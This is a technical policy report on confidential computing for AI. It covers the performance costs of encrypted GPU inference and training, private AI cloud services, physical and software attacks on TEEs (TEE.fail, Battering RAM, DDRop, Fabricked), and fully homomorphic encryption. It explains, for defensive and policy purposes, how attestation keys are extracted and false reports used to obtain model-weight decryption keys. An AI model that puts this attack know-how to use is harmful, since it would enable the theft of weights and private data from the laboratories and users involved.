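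### How much confidential inference costs

Published overheads are hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. If confidential computing cuts a server's throughput from 100 tokens a second to 80, the overhead is 20% as a share of the ordinary throughput, or 25% as a share of the confidential throughput. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) use the second method in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, but call the result a drop. The table uses the first method throughout.

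| Model | Hardware | Load | Output lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 10 requests a second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 5 requests a second | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 B200 | 1 to 32 at once | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
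| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), patched | 4 B200s | 32 at once | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched | 8 B200s | 32 at once | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, patched | HGX B300 server | 4 to 256 at once | 1–7.5% | Nvidia |

Much of the loss comes from the way software sends commands to the GPU. The CPU launches small programs called kernels that each do part of the calculation. Confidential mode encrypts the launch commands, which raises the time per launch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program in which each step launched 181 kernels and added one token to every active conversation. Confidential mode raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded all the launches in advance and sent them as a single unit, the time per step rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

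They offer a simple rule for predicting the delay:

Extra time per step = number of launches × about 12 microseconds

For 181 launches, the rule predicts an increase of 2.2 milliseconds, but the measured increase was 3.7 milliseconds. The overhead per launch is real, but about 40% of the increase in this test remains unexplained.

Confidential mode also causes an avoidable delay between steps. Normally, the GPU begins the next step while the CPU collects the latest tokens, but in confidential mode the GPU waits for that copy to finish. A software patch moves the copying to a separate worker so that the GPU can continue. On one GPU, the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched normal performance. This result is better evidence of the patch's effect than the table, where the patched single-GPU test used a model nine times as large. The larger model's longer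 steps would make a fixed delay matter less.

When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them slows it down in a way that patches can't fix. In Asad and Grunseid's test of all-reduce, the operation that combines results from every GPU, speed fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second, or 16%, although their paper gives the drop as 10%. The GPUs exchange most data while they read the prompt, so services that write short answers slow down more. With prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight B200s, the slowdown was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 3% for answers of 2,048. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown and still delivered 94% of the output.

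Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, but its measurements range from 92.5% to 99%. It also ran the ordinary server without an optional feature that speeds up communication between GPUs, so a customer who normally uses that feature might lose more performance. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in the field, and share Nvidia's interest in reporting small performance losses. Their account is more credible because they published the 39% loss, but independent tests of patched Blackwell systems would be useful.

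Wang and colleagues, who work for Mozilla's Anonym, measured larger losses on the older H100 and did not identify the cause. They report that users waited 22% longer for Mistral's first token. However, they sent the model 10 requests a second, while in another test the server completed only about 1.5 a second. If the requests were of similar length, they spent most of that wait in a queue. The advice to reserve 15–25% extra capacity on a single H100 is more useful, especially because the larger model reached its maximum output with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode.

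### The higher cost of training

During training, GPUs combine their results at every step, so they exchange more data. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that each step took 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11% longer for a model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only some of them at a time. They do not give batch sizes. Their headline range of 10–13% leaves out a test with 8-bit arithmetic, in which steps took 24% longer. The 8-bit setup was slower than 16-bit training even without encryption, so a company would have little reason to use it.

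Lee and colleagues measured far larger slowdowns. With four GPUs, training steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a fairly small model by current standards. Each GPU in their set-up held a full copy of the model and calculated its own gradients, the numbers used to adjust the weights. The GPUs then combined their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With *n* GPUs, this takes 2(*n* − 1) rounds, or 6 for four GPUs and 14 for eight. In every round, each GPU must encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives.

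The software usually sends gradients in many small batches so that it can communicate while it calculates. With encryption, the fixed overhead of each message outweighs this benefit. Lee and colleagues reduced GPT-2-XL's slowdown to a factor of 3.03 by sending larger batches. Asad and Grunseid divided the work differently, so the gap between the two papers' results does not measure hardware progress, though Blackwell's encryption circuits probably explain part of it.

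### The private AI clouds

Apple, Meta and Google already run confidential inference for the public. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones and computers. In 2025, Meta launched Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google announced Private AI Compute, which uses Google's own TPU accelerators.

These services aim to hide prompts from the companies that run them, so users need to know what software the companies have attested. They can learn little from a digest of that software without source code and a reproducible build. A build is reproducible only if the compiler, the container builder and the tool that packages the enclave all produce identical output each time. For builds that aren't reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or relying on a program that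 a third party has already checked.

| Service | Hardware | What outsiders could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips | Source code for some security-critical parts, and a research environment for testing the software |
| Meta Private Processing | Confidential virtual machines | Two detailed audit reports |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google TPUs | A summary of an audit by the security company NCC Group, but no source code |
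| Azure confidential virtual machines | CPU TEEs with Nvidia GPUs | The customer's own software, but not all of the cloud platform |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Amazon's Nitro System | The customer's own software, and an NCC Group review of Amazon's security claims |

At the end of 2025, neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds. Trail of Bits, a security company that reviewed Meta's system, rated this a high-severity problem because changing a single instruction could add a backdoor. Meta has since made partial progress. Apple gives researchers the most material to examine, while Google's users have to rely mainly on the auditors.

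Trail of Bits also found that Meta's attestation documents did not include a fresh number from the user. An attacker who physically extracted a server's key could have reused an old document indefinitely to impersonate the server. Meta fixed the flaw.

Apple and Meta also try to hide who sent each request. A separate company runs a relay that removes the user's internet address before passing on the encrypted request, which the relay can't read. The server can read the request but can't identify the sender, so an attacker who controls one server can't easily steer a particular person's requests to it. The relay doesn't protect model weights, because a thief could target any server that runs the model.

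The relay works only if the two operators do not collude and every user receives the same encryption key. Trail of Bits found that a malicious server at Meta could give someone a unique key and recognise them by it. Apple publishes its keys in a public log, which makes this kind of targeting easier to detect.

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon are at an earlier stage, and Gekker and colleagues pointed to no finished product whose software users could check. However, Azure and AWS sell components for building one. Lee and colleagues note that Azure offers confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a sample project that runs language models in AWS Nitro Enclaves. A company that rents these services can publish its own code for customers to inspect, but not the cloud company's code.

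### Trust in chip makers and abuse monitoring

Confidential computing shifts much of the user's trust from the cloud operator to the chip maker. Nvidia installs the GPU's signing key, publishes the approved firmware values and runs the service that checks GPUs against them. If someone stole Nvidia's signing keys, or a government forced it to certify altered firmware, an unsafe GPU could pass attestation. Outsiders also know little about the chips' internal design. Open designs such as OpenTitan, a security chip whose plans anyone can inspect, could make flaws harder to hide, although buyers would still need to check that the factory followed the plans.

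Customers of Azure's confidential GPUs depend on chip makers that are separate from the cloud operator. Apple, Google and Amazon, however, design the protective hardware for their own services, so their users must trust the same company to build the protection and not to bypass it. To guard against tampering by others, Apple scans circuit boards during manufacture and inspects samples of its servers after installation. Such checks matter because researchers broke several TEEs in 2025 with cheap equipment attached to the hardware, as a later section describes.

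Abuse monitoring raises a different problem, because it may require people to read messages that encryption is meant to hide. After a court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million user conversations in its dispute with the New York Times, the company said it planned to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even its own staff could not read them. It also said automated systems would look for serious misuse, such as threats to someone's life, and might send those cases to a small team of human reviewers.

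The software that looks for misuse can run inside the enclave, but any conversation it sends to a reviewer leaves the protected area. A company could later broaden the rules for which conversations are sent, and attestation would show only that the software had changed. Publishing the rules would let users see what had changed but would also help abusers avoid detection. As a compromise, the enclave could sign a public count of the conversations it releases. Users could then notice a sudden increase, but they couldn't tell whether each release was justified.

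### Research still needed

Egan (2025), in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, asks security researchers to work on attestation and key management for accelerator clusters, secure connections between accelerators, and protection of their memory. Key management becomes harder as clusters grow. If every pair of GPUs shares its own key, eight GPUs need 28 keys, a rack of 72 needs 2,556, and a cluster of 1,000 needs 499,500. Grouping GPUs under shared keys would reduce the number, but a stolen key would then expose more traffic.

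Confidential training depends on solving these problems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover its design, but note that if a company trains a model on ordinary servers, unencrypted weights exist before confidential inference begins. The company can harden those servers and destroy the unencrypted copies afterwards, or train inside TEEs from the start. TDISP, an emerging standard, may help by letting GPUs and network cards exchange encrypted data directly with a confidential virtual machine, without bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid say their hardware and drivers did not yet support it.

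Researchers and vendors also want common attestation formats. To check a server with eight Nvidia GPUs and an Intel CPU, a customer has to understand reports from both manufacturers and confirm that all the chips belong to the same protected system. AI agents complicate this. If an agent in one TEE asks a second to search a database, and the second asks a third to analyse the results, a user who checks only the first has no assurance about the others. Forough and colleagues list attestation for such chains as an open problem.

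Debugging is difficult because detailed measurements can become side channels. Nvidia's confidential mode therefore disables the usual tools for timing and tracing GPU work. This also affected performance, because some AI software uses those timers to choose the fastest way to do a calculation and can choose a slower one when the readings are false. Programmers fixed this by switching to a different clock on the GPU.

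Asad and Grunseid also found that earlier jobs could leave a GPU in a faulty state. In one test, this made a 2% overhead look like 16%. Rebooting the machine before each measurement fixed the problem. An engineer running a public service can't restart it whenever it slows down, so the monitoring tools that Gekker and colleagues want would have to distinguish a faulty GPU from a busy one.

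## TEE.fail and the physical attacks of 2025

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security firm van Schaik LLC showed that anyone able to open an up-to-date server could defeat its confidential computing protection with less than $1,000 of equipment. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses an interposer, a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the data that passes between them. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could build one from second-hand parts.

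The recorded data is encrypted, but the researchers recovered cryptographic keys from its patterns. On an Intel server with Intel's highest trust rating, they extracted the key behind all of the machine's attestation reports. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This result is narrower than the Intel one because the keys belonged to the program, not to AMD's attestation system. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the data on the memory bus.

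The researchers could use the Intel key to sign false attestation reports. They ran a programming notebook and a language-model service without TEE protection, and both passed Nvidia's confidential computing checks.

### How cheap the attacks became

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that an attacker could learn which parts of memory a program used by watching the unencrypted addresses on a memory bus. Chuang and colleagues cite an equipment cost of about $170,000 for that work, while they spent at most $1,000. Companies that relied on TEEs had often argued that such attacks needed an expensive laboratory. The $1,000 figure leaves out the researchers' skill and time, but they published their designs, so anyone repeating the attack needs less of both.

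TEE.fail extends WireTap, an attack that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue had disclosed a few weeks earlier. A separate team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed Battering RAM at about the same time as WireTap. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Another attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | What the device does | Systems affected |
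|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Reads encrypted data | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects reads and writes | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads encrypted data | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Discards writes | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2025) say WireTap mainly attacks confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly attacks integrity. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the attack defeated software fixes that Intel and AMD introduced after an earlier attack in 2024.

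The move to DDR5 mattered because the newest Intel and AMD servers use it. On 22 October 2025, the test-equipment company Keysight (2025) noted that the DDR4 attacks did not directly apply to DDR5 or to Intel TDX, which protects the virtual machines used with confidential GPUs. Six days later, the TEE.fail researchers published their DDR5 attack. It let them attack the virtual machines on which Nvidia's GPU attestation depends, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

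### Why the same data produces the same ciphertext

Server TEEs encrypt each block of memory with a secret key and the block's physical address.

Ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, value)

The encryption is deterministic because nothing in this formula changes between writes. As long as the key stays the same, writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

A toy cipher illustrates the problem. It multiplies the value by 7, adds three times the address and a secret key of 41, and keeps the last two digits. In the right-hand column, it also adds 13 times the write number, so the result changes with each write.

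| Write | Address | Value | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 70 | 83 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 19 | 45 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 70 | 09 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 73 | 25 |

An observer who sees the ciphertext 70 at address 5 after both the first and third writes knows that the program stored the same value both times. If the observer also knows that the first value was 2, they can tell that the third was 2 without having the key. The counter prevents this by making the ciphertext different for each write, even when the value is the same.

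The attack on signing keys works in much the same way. To sign an attestation report, the software builds a table of numbers that anyone could calculate, then uses a secret number, a few bits at a time, to choose entries from it. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of each entry and used this record to identify each choice. If each choice reveals 4 bits, 64 choices reveal a 256-bit secret, which, combined with the finished signature, reveals the signing key. They needed to observe only one signature. Programmers write such software so that its timing doesn't depend on the secret, but this doesn't prevent repeated ciphertexts.

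### What better encryption would cost

Chip designers know how to prevent these attacks. A counter that changes with every write stops an observer from building a dictionary. A checksum that depends on a secret key lets the processor detect altered data. Neither prevents replay, in which an attacker restores an old block together with its old counter and checksum. To detect replay, the processor has to protect the counters with further counters, in a tree whose top stays inside the chip.

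The memory overhead depends on the design. If every 64-byte block needs an 8-byte checksum and an 8-byte counter record, these take up a quarter as much memory as the data, or 128 megabytes for 512 megabytes of data and about 250 gigabytes for a terabyte. The upper layers of the tree add about 2% more.

The tree also uses memory bandwidth. If each block of counters covers eight blocks below it, the tree has 7 layers outside the chip for 512 megabytes of memory and 11 for a terabyte. In the worst case, the processor would have to make 9 or 13 reads to fetch one block of data, because it would also need the block's checksum and one counter block from each layer. Processors keep recently used counters on the chip, so the average would be much lower, but programs that access scattered locations in a large memory would slow down the most.

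Intel's original SGX, designed for personal computers, encrypted data differently on every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's server design dropped this to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Sakurai (2026) adds in *TEE Anchor* that the PC version has been discontinued, partly because of its performance. The old limit would have been far too small for AI, since 512 megabytes would hold about one two-thousandth of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. Giving up protection against physical attacks was reasonable for customers who worried only about software, but it left everyone else vulnerable. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors by updating their microcode.

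### One key, many machines

Stealing an attestation key gives an attacker more than stealing a single prompt from a server's memory, because he can then run any program on an ordinary computer and claim that it is running under protection on a genuine machine. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this by signing a report that described its software as "1000% Real Genuine TDX CVM", which no honest measurement would contain.

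This undermines the step that protects model weights in confidential inference. A key management service releases the decryption key for the weights when it receives a report with a valid signature and an approved digest. An attacker can copy the approved digest into a false report, add their own public key and sign it. The service then encrypts the decryption key with that public key, so only the attacker can read it. The attack works even if the laboratory's own servers are secure, and the attacker needs no physical access to them.

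Each Intel processor has its own attestation key, so in principle one theft compromises only one machine's identity. But a customer can't tell whether a stolen key signed a report, which is why Keysight calls this a "Break Once, Run Everywhere" attack. Intel can revoke a key it knows to be stolen, but a careful thief can keep the theft hidden.

Better protection for attestation keys would not be enough, though. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all share one master key. They extracted a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking the attestation system. AI laboratories have the same problem when thousands of servers hold copies of the same weights.

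An attacker can defeat GPU attestation without breaking the GPU, because the customer relies on the CPU's report to establish that the GPU is attached to the protected virtual machine. An attacker who can forge that report can obtain a genuine report from a GPU in another computer and present it as his own GPU's. Chuang and colleagues did this with dstack, a tool for running ordinary applications inside TDX. A customer who checks both reports finds valid signatures but can't tell from them where the work is running.

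### The vendors' reply, tested on three customers

Intel and AMD did not dispute the findings. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to a 2021 paper in which it said that its server memory encryption offers no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers. It declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD likewise says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigations.

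Intel had published the limitation years before, so it is hard to accuse the company of hiding it. Whether the exclusion is reasonable depends on who uses the chips.

Suppose a hospital rents servers from Google, trusts the data centre, and worries mainly about hackers and other tenants. Guards, biometric checks and cameras make it difficult to attach an interposer there, and the TEE still protects against a hacker who takes over the host's software. The vendors' reply is reasonable for this customer. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, thinks trying to remove the host from the set of trusted parties was a mistake. She sees the technology's purpose as making it too expensive to force a cloud company to disclose customer data.

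The hospital still has to know that its server is in Google's building. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that a TDX report from Google's cloud did not prove this. The report showed that the processor was genuine and that the firmware matched Google's, but Google publishes that firmware, so anyone with a suitable Intel server could run it at home. Reports from Microsoft's cloud did include Microsoft's signature, and Google was reportedly working on an equivalent.

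The reply is much weaker when a laboratory faces a state, which could recruit a technician, alter hardware during delivery or legally compel the owner to grant access. The Ritual engineer estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, and a successful attack on a single server could yield a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The same engineer cites US national security letters as an example of legal compulsion. These letters cover records such as subscriber details and would not by themselves give anyone access to a server, though other legal powers might. RAND's top two security levels already call for TEEs that resist physical attack, and the vendors have now confirmed that they don't claim such resistance for their current products.

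Two rival companies or countries might agree to limit how they train AI and use attestation to check compliance. The party under inspection would be the potential attacker, and it would have unlimited physical access because it would own the server and the building. Vendors themselves say today's TEEs are unsuitable for this.

Blockchain networks are the closest real test, because many let strangers contribute machines based on attestation alone. The WireTap researchers joined Secret's test network with a false attestation report and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so. Rival states can't solve the problem by admitting only trusted operators.

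The two sides could each run the same calculation on their own machines and compare the results, which would reveal cheating by either one, but both would then hold a copy of the data. Having more independent parties repeat the work improves integrity but weakens secrecy. Tamper-evident chips, which a later section covers, are an attempt to avoid this trade-off.

### Attacks that need only software

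Some attacks require no physical access, so vendors can't dismiss them as they do physical attacks. In a dissertation at the University of Lübeck, Wilke shows that a malicious host can interrupt a program on AMD SEV-SNP after every instruction. This gives the host a detailed record of the program's behaviour, from which it may infer secrets. Intel TDX has a built-in defence against this single-stepping, but Wilke found a flaw in the part that decides when to activate it.

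In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software attack that goes beyond side channels. It exploits the way AMD processors configure their internal connections at start-up. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a dishonest cloud company could use it to read protected memory and forge attestation reports, with a 100% success rate. The damage is similar to that from an interposer, but AMD treated Fabricked as a product flaw because the attack falls within its threat model. AMD assigned it a CVE and released firmware updates.

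Updates may not help if an attacker has already stolen a permanent secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors, that extracts the seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with the seed could generate those keys and sign false reports that the machine has the latest firmware.

### DDRop and the limits of integrity checks

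DDRop was the first attack to interfere actively with DDR5 memory. It makes the memory discard a write without alerting the processor, which then reads the old contents as if they were new. The attack works because server TEEs lack protection against replay. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes using it on Intel TDX to access any physical address in memory. The researchers switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its contents unencrypted and then restored the original data. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, so an attacker would need two tries on average.

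After Battering RAM, Intel recommended an optional mode that adds cryptographic integrity checks to memory. In that mode, an attacker using DDRop can't alter another customer's virtual machine, but can still start their own with a backdoor, overwrite the record of what it started, and obtain a valid attestation report describing a legitimate program. The checks confirm that the data in memory is properly encrypted, but not that it is current. The mode is therefore worth turning on, but it doesn't make attestation reliable against someone with physical access to the hardware.

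DDRop did less damage on AMD than on Intel. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies again placed the attack outside their threat models and that no simple software patch is possible.

### Proving where a server is

Since the encryption in existing servers can't be repaired, most proposed fixes are meant to establish who controls the machine. Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses each processor's unique identifier. A bank or cloud company reads the identifiers of its own servers and signs a certificate for each. A customer checks the ordinary attestation report, then checks that the processor named in it has a certificate from the right organisation.

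This would stop the thief in the garage, because the chip maker's certificate ties his stolen attestation key to the processor it came from, which isn't on the bank's list. It would not stop an employee who extracts a key from one of the bank's own servers. Someone could also steal a key before the bank buys the server, so Sakurai suggests resetting the machine when it arrives to replace its keys.

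| Proposal | Who vouches for the server | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD only, and apparently closed to other owners |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The server's owner | Intel only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a TPM | Adds the TPM's own weaknesses, and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | A prototype, tested on Arm only in emulation |

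*Proof of Cloud* (2025) set out the third approach, and the timings come from its own measurements. Sakurai reports that TEE Anchor adds about 5 milliseconds to a check. He designed it and so has reason to prefer it, but Intel's scheme rests on much the same idea. Speed also matters little for a check that a server performs once before it receives the weights. An alliance also called Proof of Cloud sends human witnesses to confirm which processors a provider holds. This avoids relying on the provider's word alone but would be slow for a company with hundreds of thousands of chips.

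Location checks may also help against the relay attacks described earlier, in which a customer checks a genuine enclave but sends data to a different machine. Including the connection's public key in the attestation evidence may not fully prevent these attacks. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection, and none prevented them. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing.

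All these schemes assume that the organisation named in the certificate guards its servers well. Checking this requires a way to detect tampering. The early DDR5 interposers slowed memory down, so an owner might have noticed them by measuring its speed, but DDRop runs at full speed and takes only minutes to install. Physical inspections and sealed cases with sensors would be harder to evade. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on chips that store no signing key and regenerate it from tiny variations in the silicon, which probing would tend to destroy. Its work on that component alone is a four-year programme.

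### The UK's request for resistance to side channels

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail were already public, along with the vendors' refusal to fix them, when the Confidential Computing Consortium left side channels out of its reply to the UK government. Officials who fund work on side channels will have to specify whether they mean attacks by software or by someone with access to the hardware. Otherwise, a supplier could sell a server that meets a software-only requirement but that a technician can defeat in 15 minutes.

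In the near term, the government could require its suppliers to prove ownership of each processor and to turn on the stronger integrity mode. Recent Intel servers support both.

A lasting repair needs new hardware. Chuang and colleagues call for research into memory encryption that produces different ciphertext on every write and still works at terabyte scale. The problem is well defined and the result can be measured, so it is a good candidate for public money, especially since neither Intel nor AMD has announced a plan to solve it. Britain also has people who know the attacks well, such as David Oswald of Durham University, who worked on both Battering RAM and DDRop. The consortium is funding his search for side channels in GPUs.

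## Computing on encrypted data and DARPA's DPRIVE programme

The physical attacks of 2025 worked because a TEE's processor must hold the key to the data it protects. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), only the customer has the key. An interposer on the server's memory bus would record ciphertexts that even the server's owner can't read. However, FHE is slow, and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was funding work on that problem several years before OpenAI published its list.

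### Adding numbers without decrypting them

A toy version of FHE can encrypt the messages 0, 1, 2 and 3. All its arithmetic is modulo 1024, so 1024 wraps around to 0. The customer multiplies the message by 256 and adds a little noise. To hide the result, the customer then picks a random number, multiplies it by a secret key and adds the product as a mask.

Masked value = (random number × key) + (256 × message) + noise

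The server receives the random number and the masked value. In this example the key is 77.

| | Random number | Mask | 256 × message | Noise | Masked value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of 1 | 600 | 120 | 256 | 5 | 381 |
| Encryption of 2 | 215 | 171 | 512 | −9 | 674 |
| Sum | 815 | 291 | 768 | −4 | 31 |

The server sees only the first and last columns and adds up each one. The customer multiplies 815 by the key to get the mask, 291, and subtracts it from 31, which gives 764 modulo 1024. The nearest multiple of 256 is 768, so the answer is 3.

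Without noise, anyone who knew a few of the messages could work out the key with ordinary algebra. Real schemes use a long list of secret numbers instead of one, and their security depends on the same kind of noisy equations as ML-KEM's.

The noise also limits how much the server can compute. Once the total noise reaches 128, the result is halfway between two messages and the customer may round to the wrong one. If each new ciphertext has noise of up to 9, the server can safely add no more than 14 of them, which keeps the total at or below 126.

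### Why multiplication is costly

Multiplication uses up this allowance much faster. Leaving the masks aside, the server multiplies two noisy values and divides by 256 to restore the scale:

(256m₁ + e₁)(256m₂ + e₂) / 256 = 256m₁m₂ + m₁e₂ + m₂e₁ + e₁e₂/256

Each message now multiplies the other's noise. With messages of up to 3 and noise of up to 9, the product has noise of up to about 54. Multiplying two such products could raise the noise above 320, so the toy scheme can fail after two rounds of multiplication.

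Multiplying two masks produces a term containing the square of the secret key, which ordinary decryption can't handle. The server has to remove this term with an evaluation key, which contains encrypted information about the secret key. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a system for running encrypted models on several GPUs, puts the evaluation keys for machine learning at 10 to 50 gigabytes.

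A larger modulus leaves more room for noise but makes every operation slower. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under FHE, uses a modulus of 1,763 bits, compared with 10 bits in the toy example. At that size, one ciphertext takes up about 29 megabytes and holds at most 32,768 numbers.

### Bootstrapping

Decryption would remove the noise, but the server has no key. According to The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption, cryptography's holy grail, inching closer to mainstream use*, it took thirty years before Craig Gentry showed that FHE was possible. His solution was bootstrapping, in which the customer gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key and the server carries out the decryption steps, subtracting the mask and rounding, under encryption. This produces a new encryption of the same message whose noise comes only from the bootstrapping, so the server can go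 on computing.

Most encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, which handles approximate decimal numbers and packs thousands of them into each ciphertext. Every multiplication uses up part of the ciphertext's modulus, and bootstrapping restores it. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 5,890 bootstraps to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B. One bootstrap took 14.5 milliseconds on a B200 GPU. At that speed, all the bootstraps would account for about 85 of the 241 seconds it took to process the prompt on one GPU.

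### What a language model needs

CKKS offers three operations: addition, multiplication and rotation, which shifts all the numbers in a ciphertext by the same number of places. A server can build matrix multiplication from these. To multiply the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the encrypted list (5, 6), the server multiplies the list by the diagonal (1, 4) to get (5, 24). Then it rotates the list to (6, 5) and multiplies by the other diagonal, (2, 3), to get (12, 15). Adding the two results gives the product, (17, 39).

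The server can leave the weights unencrypted, but it has to encode them in the same format as the ciphertexts. For Llama-3-8B, this encoding expands the weights from roughly 16 gigabytes to 112 terabytes. Jayashankar and colleagues found a way to compress the encoded weights to 982 gigabytes.

Softmax is harder because it uses exponentials and division to turn a list of scores into shares that add up to 1, and CKKS has neither operation. Engineers replace such functions with polynomials that closely match them over a limited range. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 is a good substitute for the exponential function when x is −0.5, where it gives 0.604 instead of 0.607, but not when x is −5, where it gives −12.3 instead of 0.007.

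In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the range small by shrinking the scores first. They then square the shares and rescale them to add up to 1, which has the same effect as doubling the scores. For example, shares of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. Most of Llama's layers need two of these doublings, and the last needs five.

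Fan and colleagues chose the ranges by measuring the model's internal values on sample text and adding a safety margin. A prompt unlike the samples could still produce values outside these ranges and result in nonsense, and the server couldn't detect this because it can't read the values. Jayashankar and colleagues leave robustness to unusual or hostile inputs for future work. This gap deserves more attention than it gets, since people sometimes design prompts to make a model behave unusually.

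The approximations seem to do little harm on ordinary text. Fan and colleagues report that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose only from 12.67 to 12.79. However, they measured this without encryption, and their preprint leaves the figure for the encrypted model blank.

### DPRIVE and Intel's Heracles chip

DARPA launched Data Protection in Virtual Environments (DPRIVE) in March 2020 to develop chips for FHE. DARPA (2020) said an earlier programme, PROCEED, had shown what FHE could do on ordinary processors and how much it slowed them down. According to DARPA's *Data Protection in Virtual Environments*, the new target was to bring FHE within a factor of ten of the speed of unencrypted computing. Route Fifty's *DARPA picks teams to bring homomorphic encryption to life* (2021) reported the choice of four research teams on 8 March 2021. Duality Technologies, Galois,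 Intel and SRI International led the teams.

It is unclear how much FHE slowed computation when the programme began. DARPA (2021) quoted its programme manager, Tom Rondeau, as saying that a millisecond of work on a laptop would take weeks under FHE, which implies a slowdown of about a billion times. Intel quotes him as estimating a million times, which would turn a millisecond into 17 minutes. The slowdown varies greatly between tasks, so a target of a tenfold slowdown means little without a specified task. Intel aimed for a speed-up of 100,000 times, which would meet the target if the original slowdown was a million times.

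Intel demonstrated its chip, Heracles, in early 2026. According to *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it* (Tom's Hardware), Intel claims that the chip performs seven basic FHE operations 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon W7-3455 processor. These speedups are 18 to 93 times smaller than Intel's goal. If FHE on the Xeon is a million times slower than unencrypted computing, FHE on Heracles would still be about 180 to 930 times slower.

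Intel also compared Heracles with a CPU, while most recent work on encrypted language models uses GPUs. Its figures cover individual operations, not a complete model. Heracles has 48 gigabytes of fast memory, about a twentieth of what Llama-3-8B's compressed weights need, so a server would have to keep sending it data.

Intel demonstrated a much smaller task, checking an encrypted vote against a database in 14 microseconds. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls the chip a proof of concept and points out that few people have FHE workloads to speed up. Comparable measurements of finished chips from the other three teams do not appear to be public.

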